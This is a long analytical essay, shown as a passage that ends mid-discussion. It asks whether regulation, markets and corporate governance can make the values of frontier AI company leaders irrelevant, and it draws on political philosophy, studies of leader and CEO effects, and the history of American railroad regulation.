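# Can institutions make the values of AI company leaders stop mattering?

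## The claim and the argument behind it

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful exist, and the public in the West knows most of them by their leaders: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In an April 2026 article, *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, The Economist wrote that these five hold the fate of Western civilisation in their hands.

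The worry about AI company leaders concerns a fairly small set of decisions. They decide what a model will refuse to do. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman explaining in October 2026 how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. He said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people's agency. Leaders also decide when the public gets a model. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Hassabis once expected scientists and world leaders to govern the lab that built modern AI, and expected the public to see it only after the lab had solved the big problems. Leaders decide who may use the technology, too. The American military already does, and Altman and Musk have shown more enthusiasm for this than Amodei. Finally, leaders set the pace of development. Amodei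 has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged colleagues to keep it secret, then decided that America had to build the bomb or lose to Nazi Germany.

VandeHei, drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, sketched these characters because he believes that knowing what motivates each man helps explain his company's strategy. Others think that regulation, markets and corporate governance will shape what AI companies do, as they came to shape earlier industries, and that it matters little who leads the companies. They claim that institutions will neutralise the leaders' values, meaning that institutions will constrain each leader so that replacing them with someone of different values would change little of consequence. A leader's values here are what the leader cares about and how they rank those things, as distinct from their skill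 or knowledge.

This claim is easily confused with the claim that a leader's values *ought* not to matter. Gadinis (2026) wrote *Musk vs. Altman* under a headline stating that AI safety cannot be one man's job, and Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to choose how much harm the world should accept. But Austin also thinks that no one in the US federal government seems willing to stop Altman, and so complains that the leader's values do matter a great deal.

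Some of the leaders express a similar unease. Amodei told an interviewer that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that who ended up leading the companies was somewhat random (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In a January 2026 essay, he listed AI companies themselves as a tier of risk, since they could use their products to brainwash their users (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's warning to the world*). Altman has said he fears that a handful of companies or people will end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Neither man talks as though institutions have already solved the problem. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have each published a plan for regulation, though their companies also have an interest in which rules are adopted. Constantin (2026) found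 in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the three agree on independent testing and a US-led body but disagree on Washington's role.

"Institution" has a broad meaning in this debate. Outside the company, legislators pass laws, regulators apply them, and courts can order a company to change its conduct or split itself up. Markets count too, because customers can leave, and investors and suppliers of computing power can withhold what a frontier company needs. Inside the company, the institutions are the board, which in most companies hires and fires the chief executive, and the staff. AI research needs people whose training takes years, and they are few and in enormous demand. Brookings' *Researchers united* explains that this gives them an unusual degree of influence over their employers.

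### Barnett's argument from markets and regulation

Barnett (2024) made the case directly in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk write. Barnett was responding to the idea that the first team to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) would determine what such systems value. Barnett doubted that there would be a "first AGI" in any meaningful sense, and thought AI systems would more likely become more general and capable gradually, under the same pressures as before. Companies usually cater to what customers want because rivals outcompete them when they don't, and laws constrain them further. These market and legal pressures had already affected how OpenAI commercialised GPT-4, and Barnett saw no strong reason to expect that to change.

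Barnett guessed that people who disagree picture two stages. In the first, companies sell narrow AI products whose values come mostly from markets and regulation. In the second, general AI arrives and takes its values almost entirely from the intentions of the team that built it. Barnett advised dropping the second stage and imagining the first continuing indefinitely. Anyone who accepts that should worry relatively less about the intentions and moral virtues of people such as Altman, and much more about market structures and institutions.

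Barnett's claim is more modest than the claim that institutions will make leaders' values stop mattering. Barnett gave developers' values a "relatively minor role" rather than none, and assumed that researchers would solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The claim is also narrower, because it concerns the values of AI systems. Those values are closely tied to what a model refuses, but have much less to do with how fast a company proceeds or whether it works for an army.

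Barnett also conceded that training and running AI models brings large economies of scale, so a few firms may dominate and competitors may struggle to unseat them. In the extreme case, a government might take over AI development and monopolise it. Developers might also become very rich, which would give them disproportionate social and political power. Barnett thought these points justified caring somewhat about the motives of frontier developers, but did not think they made those motives the main influence on what AI systems value.

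A commenter, skluug, preferred Barnett's picture to the one in which a single team decides everything, but expected powerful AI to reallocate power radically. States derive their power from a monopoly on force. Skluug argued that before human labour becomes obsolete, there is likely to be a period in which whoever develops and deploys AI most effectively can upset those monopolies, and AI developers start with expertise and a first-mover advantage. This objection goes deeper than Barnett's own concessions because regulation constrains a company through the power of the state that enforces it. If AI changes the balance of power between state and company, the long record of successful regulation becomes a poor guide to whether regulation will constrain AI companies.

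Barnett later took a stronger line with Besiroglu and Erdil. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argued that physical constraints and economic incentives fix the broad course of technology whatever anyone chooses. Much of its evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If the argument works, leaders are unimportant, but institutions are nearly as unimportant, since bans and steering only delay what is coming. That is in tension with Barnett's earlier advice to attend to institutions. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejected such total determinism and held that people can still advance some technologies ahead of others.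 *All Watched Over* (2026) makes the related point that people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against safety and individual autonomy.

A reader can accept the evidence on invention without accepting the conclusion about leaders. The telephone would probably have been invented without Bell, but who could have one, and on what terms, was a separate question. Most of the decisions that worry people about AI leaders are likewise about who gets the technology and on what terms.

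### The comparison with earlier tycoons

Barnett's premise that companies are heavily constrained is a generalisation from experience, so it can be checked against past industries. The Economist compared the AI leaders with American tycoons across 11 waves of technology over 150 years, from railways to the internet. For each wave, its journalists picked the five people most responsible for controlling, distributing and popularising the technology. They scored each person on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, on personal wealth, and on a subjective judgement of how far the person controlled the business. They then scaled the figures against benchmarks of the time, such as GDP or population. The data for many early tycoons are poor, partly because some disguised their fortunes, and The Economist offered the result only as a best estimate.

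Henry Ford came first. John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil was richer, and his wealth peaked at around 1.5% of American GDP, but Ford employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925, and his family had owned the whole company since buying out the minority shareholders in 1919. Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth. Musk came eighth, more for cars and rockets than for AI, and Zuckerberg came 11th, for social media. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were all in the bottom half. Their labs had relatively few workers, and as of April 2026 none of the three controlled his company as fully as Ford had. OpenAI's board had briefly ousted Altman in November 2023, Amodei owned only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis had superiors at Google.

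A ranking like this measures how much power a person held, which is at best indirect evidence of how much their values mattered. Head count seems an especially doubtful measure for companies whose product does work that people used to do. The Economist itself acknowledged that few past tycoons had the same potential to shape so many industries, and that the AI leaders may be many years from their peak.

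What governments did to the earlier tycoons is more useful for Barnett's side. During the market meltdown of 1907, the banker John Pierpont Morgan personally acted as America's central bank. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, partly to avoid another rescue of that kind. This is as plain a case as any of an institution taking over decisions that had rested on one man's judgement. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and new rules in the 1930s limited the use of giant holding companies as a means of control. Microsoft faced a break-up order in 2000 and won a reprieve on appeal, but the case left it chastened.

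But all of these curbs came after the power had accumulated, and they dealt with market power and finance. Ford also used a newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, to spread antisemitism, which none of the curbs The Economist listed would have addressed. The Economist still judged that individuals often drive capitalism's most important phases, and that a new Rockefeller or Ford is likely to emerge soon enough.

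### Hume, Madison and Popper

Philosophers debated this question about governments long before anyone asked it about companies. In "That Politics May Be Reduced to a Science", an essay of the 1740s, David Hume (*Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*) asked whether forms of government really differ or whether everything depends on the people who run them. He accepted the second view only for absolute governments. One example was the French monarchy, under which France was wretched in Henry III's reign and seemed transformed in Henry IV's. Hume attributed the whole change to "the temper and conduct of these two sovereigns". Under a well-made free constitution, he argued, the checks make it "the interest, even of bad men, to act for the public good".

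Hume used Genoa as evidence. The Genoese state was full of sedition and disorder, while the bank of St George, run by the same people, kept its integrity for several ages. Hume credited the difference to the rules of the two bodies. One city is thin evidence, and the bank may have attracted the steadier Genoese, but the comparison is still useful because it holds the people roughly fixed and varies the institution. Applying Hume's distinction to companies raises the awkward question of whether a firm under a dominant founder is closer to the free constitution or to the France of the two Henrys.

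James Madison applied the same idea to the design of government in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He argued that officials need the constitutional means and personal motives to resist one another, so that ambition counteracts ambition. For this to work, the members of each branch must depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay. Madison thought that "opposite and rival interests" could make up for a lack of better motives throughout human affairs, "private as well as public", which gives some support for extending the idea to business.

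Philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule. Karl Popper (1988), in *the open society and its enemies revisited*, restating a theory from 1945, asked instead how to avoid situations in which a bad ruler causes too much harm. He thought the best answer so far was a constitution that lets a majority dismiss the government without bloodshed, though he did not claim that majorities usually judge well. This falls short of neutralising a leader, because citizens still live with a government's values until they vote it out. Popper also warned of a "human factor" in every institution. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, human choice and idiosyncrasy mean that no design wholly governs what the people inside it do.

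### The argument in five conditions

From these sources one can assemble an argument with five premises:

1. **Reach.** Rules cover the choices on which leaders with different values would differ.
2. **Authority.** Somebody can enforce those rules against a company that resists.
3. **Independence.** The companies do not control the people who make and apply the rules.
4. **Timing.** The rules bind before leaders make choices that nobody can reverse.
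5. **Replaceability.** Somebody can overrule the leader or remove them.

Therefore, replacing the leader of an AI company with someone of different values would change little of consequence.

"Rules" has to include market pressure here, or it would exclude Barnett's argument. If a company will reliably lose its customers for doing something, it is under a kind of rule that its customers enforce.

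Reach matters only where leaders disagree, and Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that they clashed publicly in November 2026 over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Authority and independence can fail even where good laws exist, as Hume's account of the Roman provinces illustrates. Rome had laws against extortion by its provincial governors. Cicero secured the conviction of Verres, one of the worst offenders, but Verres still lived to old age in luxury. Cicero suggested that the provinces would be better off without the laws, because a governor who expected to bribe his judges had to plunder enough for them as well as for himself.

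Barnett's concessions amount to ways these conditions could fail. If a few firms dominate, customers cannot switch and lose their power of enforcement. If developers grow rich enough to sway politics, independence suffers. Skluug's reply targets the authority condition. The timing condition depends heavily on Barnett's assumption of gradual progress, since legislators and courts tend to move slowly and a sudden jump in capability could outpace them.

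The first four conditions mainly concern rules from outside the firm. The fifth, replaceability, concerns control from inside, by the board, the owners who elect it and, less formally, the staff. The conclusion does not need all five for every decision. Suppose a law forbids selling a certain kind of model, a regulator can enforce it, the industry did not write it, and it takes effect before anyone sells one. Then the leader's opinion of such sales hardly matters, and neither does the board's power to dismiss the leader. But the first four conditions work only together, because a rule that nobody enforces, or that takes effect after the sale, leaves the leader about as free as no rule would.

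Replaceability matters when the rules don't cover a decision, which is bound to happen because no legislature can list all the uses of AI in advance. A board could in principle constrain a leader in such cases without outside help. It would need the legal power to do so, and it would have to learn of the decision in time. Its members would also need to owe their seats to someone other than the leader, which is Madison's point about appointments. Even then, the directors' values would replace the leader's on that decision, so it would matter who chose the directors.

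The claim therefore requires that, for each important decision, either all four outside conditions hold or the company has an effective internal check. Someone defending the claim has to show this separately for refusals, release, access and pace, whereas a critic needs to find only one decision of great consequence that escapes both kinds of constraint.

Even if the conclusion holds, it would not guarantee good outcomes, because constraints can restrain a scrupulous leader as well as a reckless one. Amodei says that warning the public about AI's dangers runs against Anthropic's commercial interest. If that is true, he still has some discretion despite market pressure, and the warnings would stop if that pressure removed it.

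## What it means for a leader's values to matter

The argument depends on comparing what happens under one leader with what would have happened under another. Nobody can rerun OpenAI's history with a different chief executive, so the comparison needs a method. Political scientists worked on one in the 1960s, when most of them were reluctant to explain politics by the psychology of the people involved.

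### Acts and actors

Greenstein (1967), in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, answered the sceptics by separating two questions that people tend to confuse: whether the outcome would have been different without the act ("action dispensability"), and whether someone else in the same post would have acted differently ("actor dispensability").

A leader's values matter only if the leader's act affects the outcome and other people in the post would be likely to act differently. A judge who must impose a fixed sentence meets only the first condition. The sentence puts someone in prison, but every other judge on that bench would have imposed it too, so the judge's opinions don't explain the outcome. A chief executive might meet only the second condition by refusing on principle to sell a model to a customer when any other executive would have made the sale. If the customer buys an equally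 good model from a competitor the next morning, the refusal has changed very little.

Greenstein argued that an act is more likely to change the outcome when the situation is open to restructuring, as European politics was in the 1930s. It also helps if the actor holds an influential position and has the skill to use it. He argued that people in the same post are more likely to act differently when the situation is ambiguous, because it is new or complex or sends contradictory signals. They also differ more when the alternatives carry no penalty and when there are no settled expectations of how they should act. Strong convictions can also lead a person to risk penalties that would deter others.

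Regulators mostly constrain the actor, by penalizing some choices. Competition can also constrain the actor, by punishing unpopular choices, but it makes the act itself matter less too, since a rival may supply whatever one company withholds. This second effect is much weaker when a company does something than when it declines to, because competitors' restraint does not undo one company's release of a dangerous model.

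Greenstein noted that, strictly speaking, the actor's personal characteristics are dispensable, not the actor, since somebody has to do the job. For rough reasoning, he recommended "imagining how other available actors would have performed" in comparable circumstances. This replacement test is to ask what would have happened if another plausible person had held the same post in the same circumstances.

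A "plausible" replacement should be someone who had a realistic chance of getting the job. Comparing leaders with a fanatic would make every leader seem to matter, while comparing them with a deputy who agrees with them about everything would make none seem to matter. "The same circumstances" is also hard to define, because leaders shape their circumstances. Greenstein warned that an able actor changes the environment, so anyone who takes the environment as given at one moment will underestimate the individual. For example, a chief executive who has spent five years choosing directors and lobbying legislators may face a friendly board and a weak law. If the comparison imagines a replacement taking over on the day of a decision, it treats the board and the law as circumstances, although the leader helped to make them. The comparison is fairer if it starts when the leader took the post.

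### Values, beliefs and competence

A new leader differs from the old one in many ways besides values, including ability. To isolate the effect of values, one has to imagine a replacement with the same ability and knowledge but different priorities.

Suppose a company releases a model with a dangerous flaw. Its leader may have cared about such flaws but hired people who did not know how to look for them, or may have suspected the flaw and preferred to launch on time. The public sees the same release either way. Even two leaders who care equally about safety may test for very different lengths of time if one of them thinks the model is harmless. Better evidence could settle this factual disagreement, but evidence alone would not change the decision of a leader who understood the danger and accepted it.

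A leader's values can never be perfectly separated from their competence. A leader who cares about safety will probably hire better safety researchers, so after some years a difference in values looks like a difference in competence. But we need the distinction to judge evidence, because companies could do better under some leaders than under others even if all those leaders wanted exactly the same thing.

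### An example: how long to test a model

Suppose three people, A, B and C, might plausibly run the same AI company. They are equally able and have the same information, and they differ only in how they weigh the risks of a new model against the downsides of delay. Left to themselves, A would test the model for 10 days before release, B for 60 and C for 120. The range, 110 days, is one measure of how much their values affect testing time.

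| Rule | A | B | C | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 days | 60 days | 120 days | 110 days |
| Minimum of 45 days | 45 days | 60 days | 120 days | 75 days |
| Fixed period of 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 0 days |

A legal minimum of 45 days changes only A's behaviour. Replacing A with B used to add 50 days of testing and now adds 15, but replacing B with C adds 60 days with or without the law. Most safety rules are minimums like this, so they don't change the differences among cautious people. Market pressure can act as a maximum. If customers would leave a company that tested for more than 70 days, C would stop at 70, and with the legal minimum also in force the range would fall to 25 days.

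A fixed period of 60 days reduces the range to zero, so the leader's values no longer matter for this choice. That doesn't necessarily make the company safer. If the worst faults tend to surface around the 90th day, C would have found them without any rule, but no leader would find them under the fixed period. If testing instead finds everything important within 40 days, the 45-day minimum is already enough for safety, and the remaining range of 75 days affects only how long customers wait. The range measures how differently the leaders act, but it doesn't show whether that difference changes the outcome, which is Greenstein's other question.

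A law that sets the length of testing still lets the company decide what to test for and what to do about a bad result. It may also let the company decide whether employees can use the model during the tests, or whether an army gets it early. Under the fixed period, A could spend the 60 days on shallow tests and C could spend them on thorough ones, even though the range in days would be zero.

### National leaders who died in office

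Researchers studying real leaders cannot compare several with equal abilities. Instead, they have looked for cases in which one leader replaced another for reasons unrelated to performance. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used deaths in office to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. Simply comparing growth under successive leaders would have been misleading, because the economy helps to decide who stays in power. American voters, for instance, are more likely to re-elect an incumbent in a boom. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash is unrelated to the economy.

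Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders who held office in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and Jones and Olken could measure the change in growth for 57. They excluded assassinations because trouble in a country may provoke them. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

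Growth fluctuates anyway, so the question was whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally does. Let σ be the standard deviation of a country's ordinary yearly fluctuations and T the number of years on each side of the death. Let θ be the effect on annual growth of one standard deviation of leader quality, and ρ the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. Ordinary fluctuations then contribute 2σ²/T to the variance of the change in growth, and the change of leader contributes 2θ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the total by 2σ²/T gives

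J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

which equals 1 if leaders have no effect. Jones and Olken estimated J at 1.31, so the changes around deaths had 31% more variance than usual. With T at 5 years, σ at about 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, θ comes to roughly 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The true figure would be higher if successors tend to resemble their predecessors, because a change between similar leaders conceals how much either of them mattered.

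The effect was about 2.1 points in autocracies and did not appear in democracies. Among autocrats it was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. In Mozambique, one of the more dramatic cases, Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land, and growth averaged minus 7.7% a year during his eleven years in power. After Machel died, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets and peace with the country's insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4%.

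Taken at face value, this supports the people who trust institutions. Where a legislature and voters constrained the leader, a change of leader made no detectable difference to growth. But the result is fragile. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, pointed out that only 22 of the deaths were of democratic leaders, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in democracies. Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2013), in *Is newer better?*, showed that growth estimates vary substantially between versions of the Penn World Table, the dataset that Jones and Olken used, even though the versions draw on very similar raw data. According to Easterly and Pennings, when Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the next version, the result reversed, so that democratic leaders affected growth and autocratic ones did not.

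Later studies have partly restored the original finding. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth separately and again found more underlying variation in quality among autocrats. But they could identify a statistically significant contribution for only about 45 of 650 leaders. Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 45, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that a leader's contribution is hard to detect. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse estimate of that leader's contribution than assuming that every leader contributed nothing.

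Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, measured how closely each country's growth tracked its leaders' terms. They then shuffled the order of the leaders many times, keeping the length of each leader's term the same, and measured again. If leaders have no effect, the real order should fit the growth record no better than the shuffled ones. It fit better, and more so in autocracies than in democracies. Berry and Fowler also applied the test to American state governors and found that they affect fiscal policy and crime but not overall prosperity.

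On balance, this work suggests that constraints reduce a national leader's effect on growth, but the conclusion deserves only moderate confidence because it once flipped when the data were revised. The findings on governors are perhaps more useful for understanding AI companies, since the same official, under the same constitution, can matter for crime but not for prosperity.

### How much of a company's profit depends on its chief executive

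Research on companies has mostly relied on variance partitioning, which divides the differences in firms' results among their possible sources. A researcher takes a measure such as return on sales (net income divided by revenue) for many firms over many years. They first calculate how much of the variation is associated with the calendar year, which captures the state of the economy, then how much of the remainder is associated with the industry, and then with the firm. Finally, they calculate how much of what is left is associated with the tenures of particular chief executives, which scholars call the CEO effect.

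In *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, Quigley and Hambrick (2015) applied the method to 18,467 annual observations of 1,015 American companies. They found that the share of variance in return on sales associated with the CEO rose from 4.1% in 1950–1969 to 10.9% in 1970–1989 and 16.2% in 1990–2009. The share associated with a firm's industry fell from 38.7% to 3.7% over the same decades.

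These are shares of the differences among results, so 16.2% does not mean that chief executives produced about a sixth of profits. The rest cannot all be attributed to circumstances, because in the last period 44.7% of the variance was not explained by anything Quigley and Hambrick measured. They suggested that the chief executives' share rose because shareholders began to demand higher returns, which pushed executives into bolder bets. They also pointed to faster competition and to the wider options executives had, including foreign markets and outsourcing. If they are right, American business leaders gained discretion during the second half of the twentieth century, which would count against the expectation that institutions tighten their hold on business over time.

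Fitza (2014) objected in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that much of the measured effect could be luck. Suppose a firm's result each year came from the roll of a die. One chief executive might average 4.6 over five years and the next 2.4, and variance partitioning would attribute the difference to the executives. Short tenures make the problem worse because there are fewer rolls to average, and Quigley and Hambrick observed each executive for only about five years. Fitza examined the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012. Most of the performance credited to chief executives could be due to chance, according to Carrier Management's (2015) summary of the result.

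Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied that Fitza's method substantially overstated the role of chance. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that more advanced statistics did not avoid the problem. Berry and Fowler designed a shuffling test to distinguish leadership from luck, and found little evidence that chief executives systematically affect their firms' performance. They did find clear effects for sports coaches, so the test can detect leaders who matter.

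Luck could also account for some of the historical rise. The unexplained share of the variance in return on sales grew from 12.3% to 44.7%, and when results are noisier, more luck can be mistaken for leadership. Quigley and Hambrick found a similar rise, from 8.6% to 26.4%, with a second method, multilevel modelling, so the increase does not depend on a single method. But a run of good or bad luck that lasted most of an executive's tenure would inflate both sets of figures.

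In *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, Hambrick and Quigley (2014) argued that the usual method gives chief executives too little credit. It compares each executive with the firm's average over the whole period, which includes the executive's own results and those of their successors. By that standard, Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, rates as a poor chief executive. Hambrick and Quigley instead compared each executive's results with the firm's condition when the executive took over and with other firms in the industry at the time. They estimated the CEO effect on return on assets at 38.5%, compared with 8.7% to 31.6% in earlier American studies of profitability.

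These estimates differ too much to rely heavily on any one of them. Some of the influence attributed to a chief executive may also come from good colleagues. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017 and found that the other managers also had important effects, though smaller ones.

### Discretion and selection

An average over all large companies may be a poor guide to any one of them. Lieberson and O'Connor, who began this line of research in 1972, found a much larger CEO effect in soap and toiletries than in shipbuilding. In 1987, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed an explanation: managerial discretion, or the latitude of action open to an executive. They meant it to reconcile the view that managers' choices shape companies with the view that inertia and outside pressure leave managers little choice. In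 this report, discretion means the range of actions that laws, markets, owners and colleagues allow.

Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015) explain in *Managerial Discretion* that Hambrick and Finkelstein traced executives' discretion to the industry, the company and the executive. Executives have more discretion in a growing market with varied products and unpredictable demand, and less when regulation is heavy or when suppliers and buyers are powerful. Large, old companies are hard to redirect, especially if they have sunk money into plant. Spare cash and talent give executives more options. The executive's psychology also matters. Chief executives who believe they control events tend to take greater risks and depart from their competitors' strategies, while others in the same position may never notice that they have a choice.

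Frontier AI companies partly fit the description of companies whose executives have high discretion. Their market is growing quickly and nobody has settled how such a company should behave, but their dependence on a few suppliers of computing power reduces their executives' discretion. The theory also holds that executives have less discretion in a concentrated industry. That may be true of pricing, where a few large rivals watch one another closely, but it seems doubtful for choices that customers would punish only if they could switch to a competitor.

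Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tried to validate the theory, and that most studies measuring discretion looked at the industry and neglected factors inside the company. The theory does have some support. Hambrick and Quigley report that their estimates of the CEO effect varied between low- and high-discretion industries much as the theory predicts, and they cite earlier work that found a far larger effect in the United States than in Japan. Companies also tend to pay chief executives more where discretion is wide, so the pay of executives at regulated utilities is a useful clue to how much discretion they have.

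A leader can have wide discretion and still be replaceable, if everyone with a chance at the job would use that discretion the same way. Gautam Mukunda of Harvard Business School built a theory on this point in *Indispensable*, reviewed in *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012). Some organisations, such as the military, sift candidates for so long that the finalists are nearly interchangeable. Mukunda calls the people they choose filtered leaders. A looser process lets through unfiltered leaders, whom the organisation hardly knows, and Mukunda expects them to be "great successes or great failures".

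Mukunda tested the idea on American presidents, using eight years of national political experience in elective office as the cutoff between filtered and unfiltered. Seven of the ten highest-ranked presidents were unfiltered, including Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and so were eight of the ten lowest-ranked, including Warren Harding and Andrew Johnson. The pattern is suggestive, but it supports the theory only if unfiltered presidents were less common in the middle of the ranking. It also depends on how historians rank presidents, and Whitford and Elkind were unsure whether everyone would accept the ranking or some of Mukunda's history.

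Venture capitalists' vetting of entrepreneurs is one example of a loose process, and a founder who has led a company from the start never competed with insiders for the post. Amodei's remark that the choice of who ended up leading the AI companies was somewhat random is also consistent with a loose process. If Mukunda is right, the plausible alternatives to today's AI leaders would have varied widely, and the replacement test should show large differences wherever those leaders have discretion.

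A company that promotes only people of one outlook may behave identically under any of them, but this filters leaders' values without neutralising them, because nothing would hold back someone with a different outlook who slipped through. Jones and Olken's formula cannot distinguish filtering from neutralising. When successive leaders are alike, ρ is close to 1 and J stays close to 1, however much power each leader has.

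### Why growth and profit are poor stand-ins for values

Nearly all of this research measures outcomes that most leaders want, such as economic growth for prime ministers and profit for chief executives. A difference in growth or profit between two leaders may therefore reflect skill or luck rather than values. Conversely, two AI companies could earn the same return on sales even though one armed a government and the other refused to, and a study of profits would find no effect of leadership. So even if Berry and Fowler's finding about chief executives is correct, it does not show that institutions have stopped anyone's values from mattering.

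Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) argued in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* that profit is too far removed from the executive's decisions. They instead studied corporate social responsibility, meaning policies that companies adopt deliberately, that benefit people other than the owners, and that go beyond what the law requires. Using independent ratings of American firms, they attributed about 30% of the variance to chief executives, and the share was similar whether the policies concerned employees, the environment or human rights. The finding also held when they looked only at changes of chief executive unrelated to the firm's record.

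This figure is probably the most relevant in the literature, because it concerns choices that the law leaves open. But it is not directly comparable with Quigley and Hambrick's 16.2%, because Wernicke and colleagues used the technique that measures executives against what they inherited. That technique gave 38.5% for return on assets, so the figure for social responsibility is lower than the one for profitability. A good rating is also imperfect evidence of conviction, since an executive may fund community programmes to please customers.

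Averages can also miss the single decision that matters most. Easterly and Pennings acknowledged that their method gives a leader no credit for effects that come after the leader leaves office. Their example was George Washington, whose retirement after two terms set a precedent that probably spared the United States damaging struggles over the leadership. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare, and they may have had too few cases to detect one. A decision to release a dangerous model, or to withhold a system from an army in the middle of a crisis, would be rarer still, and no statistical study will have enough of them. The evidence has to come from examining particular decisions to find out who could have stopped them and whether another person in the post would have chosen differently.

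## Railroads: a regulator without power, then with it

The American railroads are a good test of the authority condition because federal law covered most of the choices on which owners differed well before it could be enforced. Congress passed the law in 1887, but for almost twenty years the agency applying it could not make a railroad obey. After 1906 it increasingly could. If authority matters as much as the argument assumes, a change of railroad president should have mattered more before 1906 than after.

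### What an owner could decide before 1887

In 1879 William H. Vanderbilt headed the New York Central, a trunk line between the East Coast and the Midwest. Like other railroad heads, he could charge each customer whatever he liked. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* explains that railroads competed for long hauls between big cities, but a small town on a single line had no alternative. Railroads also gave rebates (partial refunds, often secret) to large shippers such as Standard Oil, while farmers shipped too little to get them.

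These prices helped determine which towns prospered. Strub's *With Iron Interlaced* describes how railroads charged less for long hauls to Chicago than for shorter ones, so grain once bound for Iowa markets such as Dubuque went to Chicago instead.

By the early 1880s the country had too many railroad lines competing for the same traffic, and the railroads' pools (agreements to divide traffic or revenue among competitors) were breaking down. Vanderbilt's New York Central cut its rates first, and the rate war that followed brought rates down 20% by 1886. The cut mattered to every shipper and rival on those routes, but it is hard to attribute the result to the company's leader, because with so much spare track another president would probably have cut rates before long. Executives had more discretion over what to charge a town that only they served, since no competitor could undercut them.

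Some states tried to limit these practices, and in 1877 the Supreme Court let them. But in the Wabash case of 1886, the Court barred states from regulating interstate rates, which left them little power over the big trunk lines. Congress passed its own law a few months later.

### The Interstate Commerce Act, duty by duty

The Act applied to railroads as common carriers, meaning businesses legally bound to serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms. Its main duties were these:

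- **Section 1** required every charge to be "reasonable and just".
- **Section 2** banned rebates and any other device for charging two customers different prices for the same service.
- **Section 3** banned unreasonable preference for any person, company, town or kind of goods, and required railroads to exchange traffic fairly with connecting lines.
- **Section 4** banned charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, if the circumstances were "substantially similar".
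- **Section 5** banned pools.
- **Section 6** made railroads print their rates in large type, display them at every station, give ten days' notice of any increase and charge exactly what they had published.
- **Section 7** stopped them from breaking a continuous journey into artificial stages.

Customers could sue for damages and legal fees, and a director or officer who wilfully broke the law faced a fine of up to $5,000 for each offence. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee these rules. The president appointed its five members. No more than three could come from one party, and none could hold railroad shares or work for a railroad. The Commission could demand a company's books and summon witnesses.

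The Act applied widely and gave the regulator's independence some protection, but the Commission could not enforce its own orders. Merrill (2011) explains in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* that the Commission had to ask a federal court for an injunction, and that the court would treat the matter as a fresh case. The Act made the Commission's findings "prima facie evidence", which a court accepts unless someone rebuts it. Judges took this to mean that railroads could rebut the findings with new evidence.

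### The court defeats of 1897

The Maximum Freight Rate case began with complaints from shippers' organisations in Cincinnati and Chicago about the cost of sending goods south. In May 1894 the Commission found the rates unreasonable and set maximum rates for shipping to eight southern cities, including Atlanta and Birmingham. The railroads did not comply, so the Commission went to court.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had no power to make the order. Justice David Brewer reasoned that deciding whether a past rate was reasonable is a judicial act, while prescribing a future rate is a legislative one, and Congress had not clearly delegated that legislative power to the Commission. He quoted state laws that explicitly gave their commissions this power. He also noted that section 6 let railroads change their own rates after giving notice, which would make little sense if the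 Commission could fix them. After the ruling, the Commission could condemn a rate of 50 cents but could not set a lawful one, so a railroad might then charge 49.

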